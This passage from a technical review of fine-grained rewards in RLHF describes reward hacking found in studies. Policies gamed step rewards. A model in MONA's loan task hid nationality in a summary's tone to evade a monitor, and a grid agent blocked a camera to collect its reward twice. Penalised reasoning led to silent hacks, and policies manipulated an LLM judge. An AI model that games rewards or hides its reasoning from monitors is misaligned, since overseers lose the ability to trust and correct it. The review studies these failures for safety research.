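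Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3%. Almost all of that improvement came from AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, average accuracy was 46.0% with both rewards, 45.4% with process rewards alone and 45.3% with answer checks alone. The answer checks could fail. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that the checker accepted, and training collapsed within five steps.

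PURE's formula can also reward the wrong choice. Suppose a first step scores 0.3, and the policy can follow it with a step that scores 0.2 or one that scores 0.9. The worse step gets a return of 0.2 because it becomes the lowest in the solution, while the better step gets 0 because it comes after the lowest, so training favours the worse step. This is the same loss of credit to earlier tokens described for ABC. The problem does less harm when wrong steps have negative scores, because a step that becomes the new lowest then gets a negative return.

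In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy learned to exploit step rewards by writing one reasoning step and stopping. After a change to the reward model's training labels, it instead put the whole solution into a single long step, which left no separate steps to judge.

### Rewarding steps without passing later rewards back

Those failures came from mistakes in scoring or combining steps. Even with sensible step scores, a policy can use an early step to make a later reward easier to get. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to remove that incentive without anyone having to detect the hack.

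They call a hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. A step here ends when the policy receives a reward or a response from its environment, so it might be a whole turn of dialogue. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges step $i$ by its own reward plus all later ones. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, judges it by

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A},$$

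where $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

Ignoring later rewards usually biases the gradient. MONA introduces that bias deliberately, so that the policy doesn't learn from successes the overseer didn't foresee. The bias would do no harm if the overseer had perfect foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would earn.

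In MONA's first test environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose, using invented scores, that thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 0.1 for correctness, and the code then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with 0.7 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA credits the step with 0.1 in both cases.

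Ordinary training did produce trivial tests. It earned more reward than MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for code also counted as reward for writing the tests, so this comparison is cleaner than most in the RLHF literature. The result held across ten seeds. However, the setting is somewhat artificial, because Farquhar and colleagues prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

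In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were more accurate than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It called a finding favourable for a Welsh applicant but described the same finances more doubtfully for an otherwise identical English applicant. With MONA, changing the nationality had little effect on the decisions.

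The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Agents that planned further ahead blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction environment, but ordinary training never converged on the collusion they expected, so they couldn't use it to test whether MONA prevents collusion.

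MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished the task from each summary, and its decision determined the approval. The model again hid nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to the tone too. VinePPO's sampled continuations have the same weakness, so if a hack raises the final reward, VinePPO will reinforce the steps that prepare for it.

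MONA also limits performance, because a policy can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and experts first mistook for a blunder. MONA can still improve on imitating an expert, and the overseer's foresight need not be perfect. In the grid, though, when the approval was very noisy, the agent had to optimise over several steps to perform well. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think it is better to monitor those systems and fix hacks.

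### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of hacking, and they could also penalise those signs during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a model safety report, analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on the written reasoning and wasn't part of any production model. According to the figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent over the course of training, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

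If the 26% rise is in the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks fell only from 89 to 80. The pressure removed much of the language that a monitor might search for, but a careful reader could still see most of the hacks.

In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, since policies can discover more hacks during ordinary training.

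The monitor in the loan experiment probably didn't cause the concealment, though the result looks similar. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid the information. They think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. In both experiments, the policy could still earn reward from the behaviour after it stopped writing about it.

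### What carries over to preference training

Padding carries over most directly, because it can occur whenever a policy is rewarded with the sum of positive scores for parts of a response. Wu and colleagues' reward gives a positive score to each relevant, true sentence, whether or not the reader needs it. Their completeness reward also scores the whole answer for missing information, which PURE's step scores couldn't detect.

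PURE's use of the minimum step reward is harder to transfer to preference training, because one clumsy sentence rarely ruins a helpful answer the way one wrong step can ruin a proof. The minimum would still rank that answer below a single bland sentence. It might suit faults that nothing else in the response can make up for, such as instructions for building a weapon. The remedy for empty answers is also less reliable, because preference training usually has no equivalent of checking a final answer. A whole-response reward model could provide that check, but the policy can exploit its mistakes too.

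Uesato and colleagues expect their results to weaken outside mathematics. Their outcome reward model learned to recognise sound steps partly because unsound ones usually led to wrong answers. When people rate the outcome, bad behaviour can raise the rating, for example if a model manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. A reward model trained on those ratings is less likely to learn which parts of the conversation were honest.

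MONA offers little to standard RLHF, where the whole response is a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't stop a model from flattering users within one step. Scoring individual sentences doesn't provide MONA's protection either, because PPO still credits earlier tokens with rewards from later sentences.

This argument matters when preference training covers whole conversations. A policy rewarded for the total of a user's ratings could use early turns to steer the user towards requests that are easy to satisfy, a danger similar to one Uesato and colleagues describe. If the reward for each turn were only an overseer's approval of that turn, later ratings would give the policy no reason to do this, though it could still try to mislead the overseer.

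Google's finding matters for preference training whenever the reward model reads the policy's reasoning as well as its answer. Removing a penalised false claim from the answer improves the answer, but when a label penalises reasoning in which the policy admits a fault, the policy can remove the admission without correcting the fault.

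## What counts as an alignment gain

The argument for fine-grained rewards concludes that a policy is better aligned if it optimises its reward better. This is true only while the reward model's score and the quality people want rise together. Papers also call several different results "improvements", and most of these results aren't measurements of how the model behaves.

### Five results that papers call improvement

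| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Faster training | The method reaches a given score with fewer updates, tokens or hours | Whether the score is worth reaching |
| Higher training reward | The policy found responses that the reward model rates more highly | Whether the reward model is right about them |
| Higher reward at equal KL divergence | The policy changed less for the reward it gained | Whether the change was a good one |
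| More wins under an independent judge | Another model or person prefers the answers | Whether the judge has the same blind spots as the reward model |
| Better measured behaviour | A named fault, such as false claims, harmful advice, flattery or reward hacking, became rarer | Whether other faults became more common |

Cao and colleagues summarise SCAR's results as faster convergence and higher final reward, both of which are about optimisation. For ABC, Chan and colleagues report everything in the table except measured behaviour.

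Whether step rewards speed up training depends on whether it is measured in updates, tokens or time. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with step rewards estimated from sampled continuations, much as VinePPO does. After the same number of updates, the step rewards led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 percentage points. But the continuations made up 91% of all the tokens generated, so with equal tokens, GRPO made 584 updates while the step-reward method made only 50 and finished 14.3 points behind. At equal training time, it was 7.8 points behind, because a GPU generates continuations faster than it trains on them. Sampling one continuation at each point instead of four cut that deficit to 2.2 points. Fifty updates is a short run, however, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that VinePPO saved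 time compared with PPO, so the result also depends on the baseline.

A reward curve doesn't show the reward at equal KL divergence either. Chen and colleagues' S2T, for example, reached a higher reward than standard RLHF, but its KL divergence was also higher.

Their second judge could also have been more independent. S2T trained on scores from RM-Gemma-2B, and RM-Gemma-7B, a larger reward model from the same family, compared the finished policies. The choice of judge can change a ranking, as it did for their sentence-only and token-only versions.

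### More reward and more false answers

The following invented case shows how a method can do better on speed, reward, KL divergence and judged wins while making the model less honest.

Suppose a model can't reliably answer a set of questions. For each question, it either guesses confidently or says it doesn't know, and half of its guesses are false. Before training, it gives each kind of response half the time. The reward model scores a guess 1 and "I don't know" 0, because labellers tended to prefer answers that sounded sure. The model being trained also opens every response with "Sure" or "Certainly", which doesn't affect the score.

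Standard RLHF raises the guessing rate to 80%. Its updates are noisy, so the model also drifts into using one of the opening words 80% of the time. A fine-grained method assigns all the credit to the guess, leaves the choice of opening word unchanged and reaches a guessing rate of 90% in half the steps. An LLM judge that also scores confident answers higher then compares the two policies.

| | Before training | Standard RLHF | Fine-grained |
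|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Wins against the other policy | – | 8% | 18% |
| False answers | 25% | 40% | 45% |

Moving one choice from 50% to 80% adds 0.19 to the KL divergence, and standard RLHF makes two such changes. The fine-grained method makes a single, larger change that adds 0.37. Its credit assignment was perfect in that it identified exactly what raised the reward model's score, which is also why it produced more false answers.

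A judge that supplies the reward can fail badly in practice. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. The smaller judges then supplied the reward for training policies such as Llama-3.1-8B. The training reward rose whether or not the small judges reasoned before scoring. The gold-standard judge's score also rose when they reasoned first, but eventually fell when they didn't.

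The policies earned those high scores by writing answers that skipped the task and persuaded the judge that this was the right response, even though the judge's instructions included a rule against such manipulation. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, the Llama policy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training, although OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues used one reward per response, so their result is a reason for caution about judged wins in general but isn't specific evidence about fine-grained rewards.

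### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can optimise a reward model before quality falls. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels and optimised policies against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

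With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold score from reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly it erodes. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$. The gain falls to zero at $e$ times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks 1.8 above its starting point at a KL divergence of 20. At a KL divergence of 100 the gain is down to 0.8, and beyond 148 the policy is worse than before training.

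Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they tolerated more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Random error alone would not produce the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then the gold score rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Their experiment also leaves out errors that arise because people's labels don't always match what they want.

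*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's win rates instead of the gold score. This matters for RTO and TGDPO because both push a policy further in the direction DPO already moved it.

More recent work adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the average gain can't exceed

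$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses and $p$ is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. The data term has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution beats the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. A law of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

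Because logarithms grow slowly, going from a thousand comparisons to a million with $p$ close to 1 raises the maximum gain by only about 40% and slightly less than doubles the useful KL divergence. The bound holds however the comparisons are used, so within this model, redistributing a score can't raise the limit. Local labels might, because they add information. The bound is only a guide, since the model treats the quality of each response as unrelated to that of any other, while real reward models learn from similarities between responses.

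### Reward against KL divergence as a measure

The plots of reward against KL divergence for ABC and SCAR show only the proxy score, and such plots can mislead. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, their policies had a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but no measurable improvement in gold score.

Gao and colleagues also advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different algorithms have optimised. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, needed much less KL divergence than reinforcement learning both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot, and finer credit assignment is meant to produce such changes. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, similarly concludes from theory that distance from the starting model can't by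 itself be used to rank methods by how vulnerable they are to reward hacking. So a KL limit that is safe for standard RLHF may be too loose for a more efficient method.

Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning look much more alike. For a fine-grained method, the equivalent plot would show human ratings or error rates against the reward model's score.

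### Why a better optimiser can do harm sooner

In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. On the curve with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, if standard RLHF increases $d$ by 0.005 per step and a fine-grained method increases it by 0.01, they peak at about steps 900 and 450. At step 1,000, standard RLHF still has nearly all of its 1.8-point gain, while the fine-grained method's gain has fallen to 0.8. The two would be equally good if both had stopped at their peaks, but finding the peak requires a measure of quality other than the reward.

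*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested more capable optimisers by using larger models and longer training in several simulated environments. More capable agents tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In four cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold. The two rewards had been strongly correlated beforehand in most of the environments, but this did not prevent the true reward from falling.

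Finer credit could also reduce the problem. If noisy updates push a policy into odd text that the reward model scores inaccurately, less noise should reduce that drift. Slower optimization also isn't always safer, since reinforcement learning used more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ but reached a higher peak gold score.

Tests of fine-grained methods are scarce. Chan and colleagues saw no more overoptimisation with ABC than with standard RLHF, though they say they did not explore this fully. Singh and colleagues came closest to a direct test by adding step rewards to GRPO with different weights. With low weights, accuracy was within three points of ordinary GRPO's. With a high weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, and KL divergence was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs.

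The step rewards still pointed in the right direction throughout, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 to an independent estimate. Singh and colleagues consider the result consistent with overoptimisation, but a higher weight also makes each update larger, so instability could also explain it. Cheng and colleagues' PURE runs are a clearer example of overoptimisation because the process reward rose while correct answers became rarer, but they too were on mathematics.

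In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), policies that earned credit for each test their code passed began hacking slightly later than policies with all-or-nothing rewards, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. It therefore remains unclear whether partial credit for outcomes improves alignment.

None of the preference-training experiments described so far tracked a gold score past its peak for both a redistributed reward and the same reward given at the end of the response. That comparison would show whether redistribution moves the peak, raises it, or only helps training reach it sooner.

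### How the usual benchmarks produce a score

| Benchmark | Test set | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 prompts | An LLM judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, usually adjusted for length |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts | An LLM judge compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4, on a five-level scale | Win rate, sometimes adjusted for style |
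| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn conversations | An LLM judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 | Average rating |
| RewardBench | 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response | A reward model scores both responses | Share of pairs in the right order |

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes the automated pipeline that produces Arena-Hard's prompts. The pipeline picks challenging prompts from large collections of real conversations, including those from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

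LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from how good the model is overall, how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and how hard the prompt is. It then sets the length term to zero, which estimates how often the model would win with answers of the baseline's length. For example, suppose a model wins 60% of the time, which is 0.41 in log-odds, and the regression attributes 0.5 of log-odds to length. Without that term the log-odds are −0.09, and the adjusted win rate is about 48%. Arena-Hard's style adjustment works the same way but also covers formatting such as headings, lists and bold text.

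Adjusting for length can reverse a conclusion about fine-grained rewards. In Yin and colleagues' experiments with Phi-3-mini, training with sentence rewards produced a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than training with a whole-response reward (32.9% versus 29.1%). After the adjustment, it produced a lower one (25.6% versus 27.1%), because the answers were longer, averaging 2,626 characters versus 2,164. Either rate could be misleading, since the raw rate credits padding and the adjusted rate can remove real quality if the longer answers were more complete.

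Correcting for length also leaves every other bias in place. The documentation for tatsu-lab's *alpaca-eval*, the software behind the benchmark, warns that judges may favour style over factual accuracy and that the score doesn't measure the risks a model could cause. Yet many local labels are meant to reduce factual errors and those same risks.

Chan and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 0.93 between AlpacaEval 2 and human judgements as a reason to trust it. That correlation covers a whole leaderboard of very different models, and two versions of the same model are harder to tell apart. LMSYS (2024), which developed Arena-Hard, found that MT-Bench's agreement with Chatbot Arena dropped from 91.3% to 22.6% once the calculation took confidence intervals into account, while Arena-Hard's agreement was 89.1%. In Yin and colleagues' Phi-3-mini comparison, the models trained with the four unit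 sizes all scored between 7.46 and 7.65 on MT-Bench, a narrow range for scores based on 160 answers.

Chatbot Arena is an imperfect yardstick too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents companies testing models there privately and publishing only selected scores.

A "null model" that returns the same irrelevant text whatever the prompt can score highly on these benchmarks. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), it had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and averaged 9.55 on MT-Bench. Its designers wrote the text to fool the judge, though without using the benchmarks' prompts. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme by accident, but Liu and colleagues' policies learned a different way to fool judges through reinforcement learning, without anyone designing it.

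These benchmarks are also ageing. AlpacaEval's code last changed in December 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. The highest-ranked models in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* record are from 2024, though Arena-Hard now has a second version with a newer judge. RewardBench also has a successor, RewardBench 2. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is still active, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists new models as recently as October. An old benchmark can still compare two versions of a small model trained for a paper if its judge can tell good answers from merely persuasive ones.

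### Whether reward-model accuracy predicts a better policy

RewardBench measures the reward model and not the policy. It can't distinguish ABC, SCAR and RED from standard RLHF, since all of them can use the same reward model.

A reward model that scores parts of a response can do better on RewardBench without locating anything correctly. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, report accuracy 2.7 percentage points above a response-level model's, along with wins on AlpacaEval. Their model rewards changes in the score, as RED does, but for each sentence, and then takes a weighted sum:

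$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\big[r(x, c_1, \dots, c_i) - r(x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})\big].$$

Qiu and colleagues point out that with equal weights, the intermediate scores cancel and leave an ordinary response-level score. Any gain therefore has to come from the learned weights $w_i$. RewardBench tests only the sum, so it shows that the weights improved the score for whole responses, but not whether the model gave low scores to the right sentences.

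A more accurate reward model need not produce a better policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which greater accuracy did not yield stronger language models. Liu and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, judges that reasoned and judges that didn't agreed with the gold-standard judge to a fairly similar degree, yet led to very different policies.

One reason is that accuracy measures only whether the better response scored higher, while training also depends on how much higher. Suppose one reward model always scores the better response 0.02 higher, and another always scores it 0.2 higher. Both have perfect accuracy, but with a KL weight of 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of choosing the better response by 1.5 under the first and by 55 under the second. Changing the KL weight can correct for a gap that is too small everywhere, but not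 for one that is small on some prompts and large on others. Accuracy on a fixed set of responses also doesn't cover the new kinds of response that a policy discovers during training.

*RewardBench 2* treats reward model accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF. Its scores predicted performance well in best-of-$n$ sampling, where the responses come from an unchanged model, but less well in the PPO runs described earlier.

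### Measures that suit a claim about local credit

A method meant to find the faulty parts of a response should make those faults rarer. The most direct measure is an error rate for each type of fault, such as false claims, irrelevant sentences or unsafe instructions. An evaluation also needs to report the number of claims per answer and the share of questions the model declined, because a model can reduce its errors by saying less.

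The position of the errors also matters. If fine-grained rewards help because PPO receives them sooner, errors should decrease most near the start of long answers, where a reward at the end has the least direct weight. If they help because the labels are better, errors should decrease wherever the labelled faults occur.

Blind human ratings can catch problems that LLM judges miss, and Chan and colleagues say human annotators would have been the ideal standard for ABC. Raters shouldn't know which method produced which answer, and they should see the two answers in random order. Ratings from people who didn't label the training data are a better test of whether the gain is general. Raters can also mistake a convincing answer for a correct one, so factual claims still need checking against evidence.

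Tests on unseen tasks show whether a policy learned to avoid a fault in general or only on familiar prompts. Chen and colleagues tested S2T on four datasets not used in its training, including AdvBench and RealToxicityPrompts. But they compared the answers by preference, and unlike a rate of harmful answers, a win in such a comparison doesn't show how often the model complied with harmful prompts.

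Side effects need separate tests because a local reward covers only the faults that someone chose to label. Yin and colleagues checked their policies on standard tasks and found no general loss of ability. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks as well as human judgements. A calibration check compares how confident a model sounds with how often it is right. In the invented example above, this check would expose a policy that sounds sure of every guess but is wrong about half of them.

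## Ablations that isolate where the reward is placed

Good measurements of behaviour can show that a policy improved, but not which part of the training method improved it. Suppose a method that rewards individual tokens beats standard RLHF by five points. The gain may come from rewarding the tokens that mattered. But the method also gave PPO its rewards earlier, made some updates larger than others and perhaps favoured one part of every response, such as the end. To find out which of these factors produced the gain, researchers have to train policies that differ in only one of them.

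### Five versions of one training run

For a method that redistributes an existing score, five versions are enough:

- **Response-level.** The whole score arrives at the last token, with settings tuned for a late reward.
- **Uniform.** Every token gets an equal share.
- **Shuffled.** The method calculates its weights as usual, then puts them in a random order within the response.
- **Position-average.** Each token gets the weight that the method gives, on average over many responses, to tokens at that point in a response.
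- **Full method.** Each token gets its own weight.

The table shows how each version might divide a score of 10. The numbers are invented.

| Version | The | capital | is | Canberra | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Uniform | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shuffled | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position-average | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Full method | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Comparing a uniformly spread reward with a response-level reward estimates the effect of giving the reward earlier. The estimate is confounded because spreading the reward uniformly also changes the step size and length incentives.

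The gap between shuffled and uniform shows what uneven weights do when they carry no information about the tokens. Suppose a method multiplies a response's advantage $A$ by token weights $w_t$ that average 1. Over all random orders $\sigma$, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sum_t A\, w_{\sigma(t)} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big] = A \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t),$$

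which is the update with equal weights. Leaving aside PPO's limits on large updates, shuffling therefore adds noise without changing the average direction. By the same argument, shuffled token rewards average out to uniform spread, so uniform is the right baseline for them.

The position-average version tests whether a fixed preference for early or late tokens is enough. This control is particularly important for ABC, because Cao and colleagues found that ABC gives much of the reward to the final full stop. The timing of the reward alone could then help or hurt PPO, regardless of the words.

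We have good evidence that a method found the right tokens only if it beats both the shuffled and the position-average versions. Shuffling destroys the method's usual pattern of weights across positions, so a win over the shuffled version could come from that pattern. The position-average version keeps the pattern but flattens the peaks. In the table, it gives no token more than 3, whereas the full method gives "Canberra" 6. A stricter control would use the weights from a different response of the same length, which keeps the pattern and the peaks but breaks the link between the weights and the words.

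For methods built on GRPO, the response-level and uniform versions are the same run.

### Results with shuffled weights

Hu and colleagues ran the shuffled version in preference training. They started from a lightly fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base with an average reward of 3.75. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates without the length adjustment.

| Version | Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
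| GRPO, equal weights | 10.87 | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| Weights shuffled within each response | 10.73 | 32.6 | 27.0 |
| Full method | 13.35 | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| Weights that ignore the gradients' direction | −4.02 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Shuffled weights earned almost the same reward as equal weights, as the calculation above predicts, but scored 4.8 points lower on AlpacaEval. The full method beat GRPO by 12 points, which is the practical gain, and beat shuffled weights by 17, which shows that it mattered which tokens received the large weights. Both gaps are far larger than the standard deviation of 1.1 points across the full method's three seeds.

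The last row comes from a version that kept the size of the gradients but dropped the angle between them. It did much worse than random weights and ended below its starting reward. Random errors in the weights average out over many responses, but a consistent error keeps pushing the policy in the same direction.

These ablations don't include a position-average version. If Hu and colleagues' method tends to favour certain positions, such as the opening of a response, shuffling would remove any benefit from that too. I still consider this the strongest evidence so far that a redistribution method for preference training found useful tokens.

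Chen and colleagues replaced parts of S2T with simpler rules instead of shuffling its weights. Full S2T won 53.3% of comparisons with standard RLHF and lost 38.3%. When they replaced the bargaining formula with a rule that shares credit among sentences in proportion to their length, wins fell to 51.1% and losses rose to 41.3%. Replacing the network that weights the tokens with a linear layer gave 52.9% wins and 38.5% losses, so the network made hardly any difference to the win rate.

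Reversing the weights is another useful control because it tests the assumption that important-looking tokens should get larger updates, which may not be true. A comparison with equal weights alone would not test this. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) describes a method for long reasoning problems that identifies tokens to which the outcome seems sensitive. It compares giving these tokens more weight with giving them less, using the same sensitivity scores, threshold and normalisation. The paper favours reducing their weight slightly, on the grounds that this suppresses noise.

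### Credit that moves between responses

Some methods divide credit within each response but also change how much each response counts. *CreditFilter* (2026) avoids this by ranking tokens within each response, since ranking them across a training batch would move credit between responses.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two effects. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on image questions with checkable answers, using token weights that average 1 over the whole batch. A response can therefore get more total weight than its length would give it. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks.

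| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60.42% |
| Each response's average weight, applied to all its tokens | 61.16% |
| Weights shuffled within each response | 59.85% |
| Full method | 62.72% |

Changing how much each response counted produced 0.74 points of the 2.30-point gain, or about a third. The remaining 1.56 points came from weighting tokens within a response unequally. Shuffled weights did worse than equal weights here too, so uneven weights helped only when they went to the right tokens. However, the task was reasoning with verified answers, and the four figures come from repeated tests of fixed checkpoints, not from repeated training.

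### Old or new information, paid at the end or locally

Local labels need a different design because they add information as well as placing the reward locally. A two-by-two design trains a policy for every combination:

| | Paid at the end | Paid locally |
|---|---|---|
| Old information (one preference score) | 50 | 52 |
| New information (labels on the parts) | 57 | 58 |

These scores are invented. Applying the old score locally is ordinary reward redistribution. To apply the new labels at the end, we sum all the label rewards and give the total at the last token.

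The new information from the labels adds 7 points when training gives the reward at the end and 6 when it gives the reward locally, so its main effect is the average, 6.5 points. Rewarding locally adds 2 points with the old information and 1 with the new, for a main effect of 1.5. The two main effects add up to the 8-point gain from 50 to 58, and more than four-fifths of that gain comes from the labels. A typical paper would compare only 50 with 58 and credit all 8 points to fine-grained rewards.

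The interaction measures how much the benefit of local payment depends on the information:

$$(58 - 57) - (52 - 50) = -1.$$

The interaction is negative because local rewards help less once the labels are available, possibly since both fix some of the same errors. A positive interaction would mean that the labels and local rewards work better together than we would expect from their separate effects.

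An interaction is harder to measure than a main effect. If the four scores are independent and each has a standard error of 1 point, the standard error is also 1 point for each main effect, but 2 points for the interaction. Neither the 1.5-point placement effect nor the interaction in this example would then be clearly different from zero.

Wen and colleagues' experiment fills the bottom row of such a table, because they gave similar factual labels as rewards both at the end of the response and locally. Filling the top row would require the same comparison between an ordinary preference score and a redistributed version of it. The two kinds of reward would also need a similar scale, because if the label totals vary twice as much between responses as the preference scores do, the same KL weight restrains the policy only half as much relative to the reward.

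An ablation can also shuffle the labels, keeping each answer's total penalty but moving the individual penalties to random sentences. If the policy trained this way does just as well, the labels' locations weren't helping.

Han and colleagues report a full two-by-two ablation, although its factors are two components of their token weights. One component measures how closely a token relates to the image, and the other scales the features by how much they vary. Accuracy was 60.74% with neither, 60.98% with the image measure alone, 60.52% with scaling alone and 62.72% with both. Removing the image measure from the full method lowered accuracy by 2.20 points, and removing scaling lowered it by 1.74. These losses add up to 3.94 points, but the two components together had gained only 1.98. Nearly all the benefit required both components, so removing one at a time counted it twice. Wu and colleagues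 also removed one reward model at a time, so their ablation could have the same problem.

### What the versions need to have in common

These comparisons work only if the versions are alike in other ways, and some of the requirements conflict.

| What to match | How to match it | What may then differ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model and prompts | Same checkpoint, prompts and order | – |
| Total reward | Same sum for every response | Size of the updates |
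| Tuning effort | Same number of trial runs | Final settings and KL divergence |
| Compute | Same GPU hours | Number of updates |
| KL divergence | Compare checkpoints at equal KL | Training time |
| Response length | Compare answers of similar length | Any real benefit of a different length |

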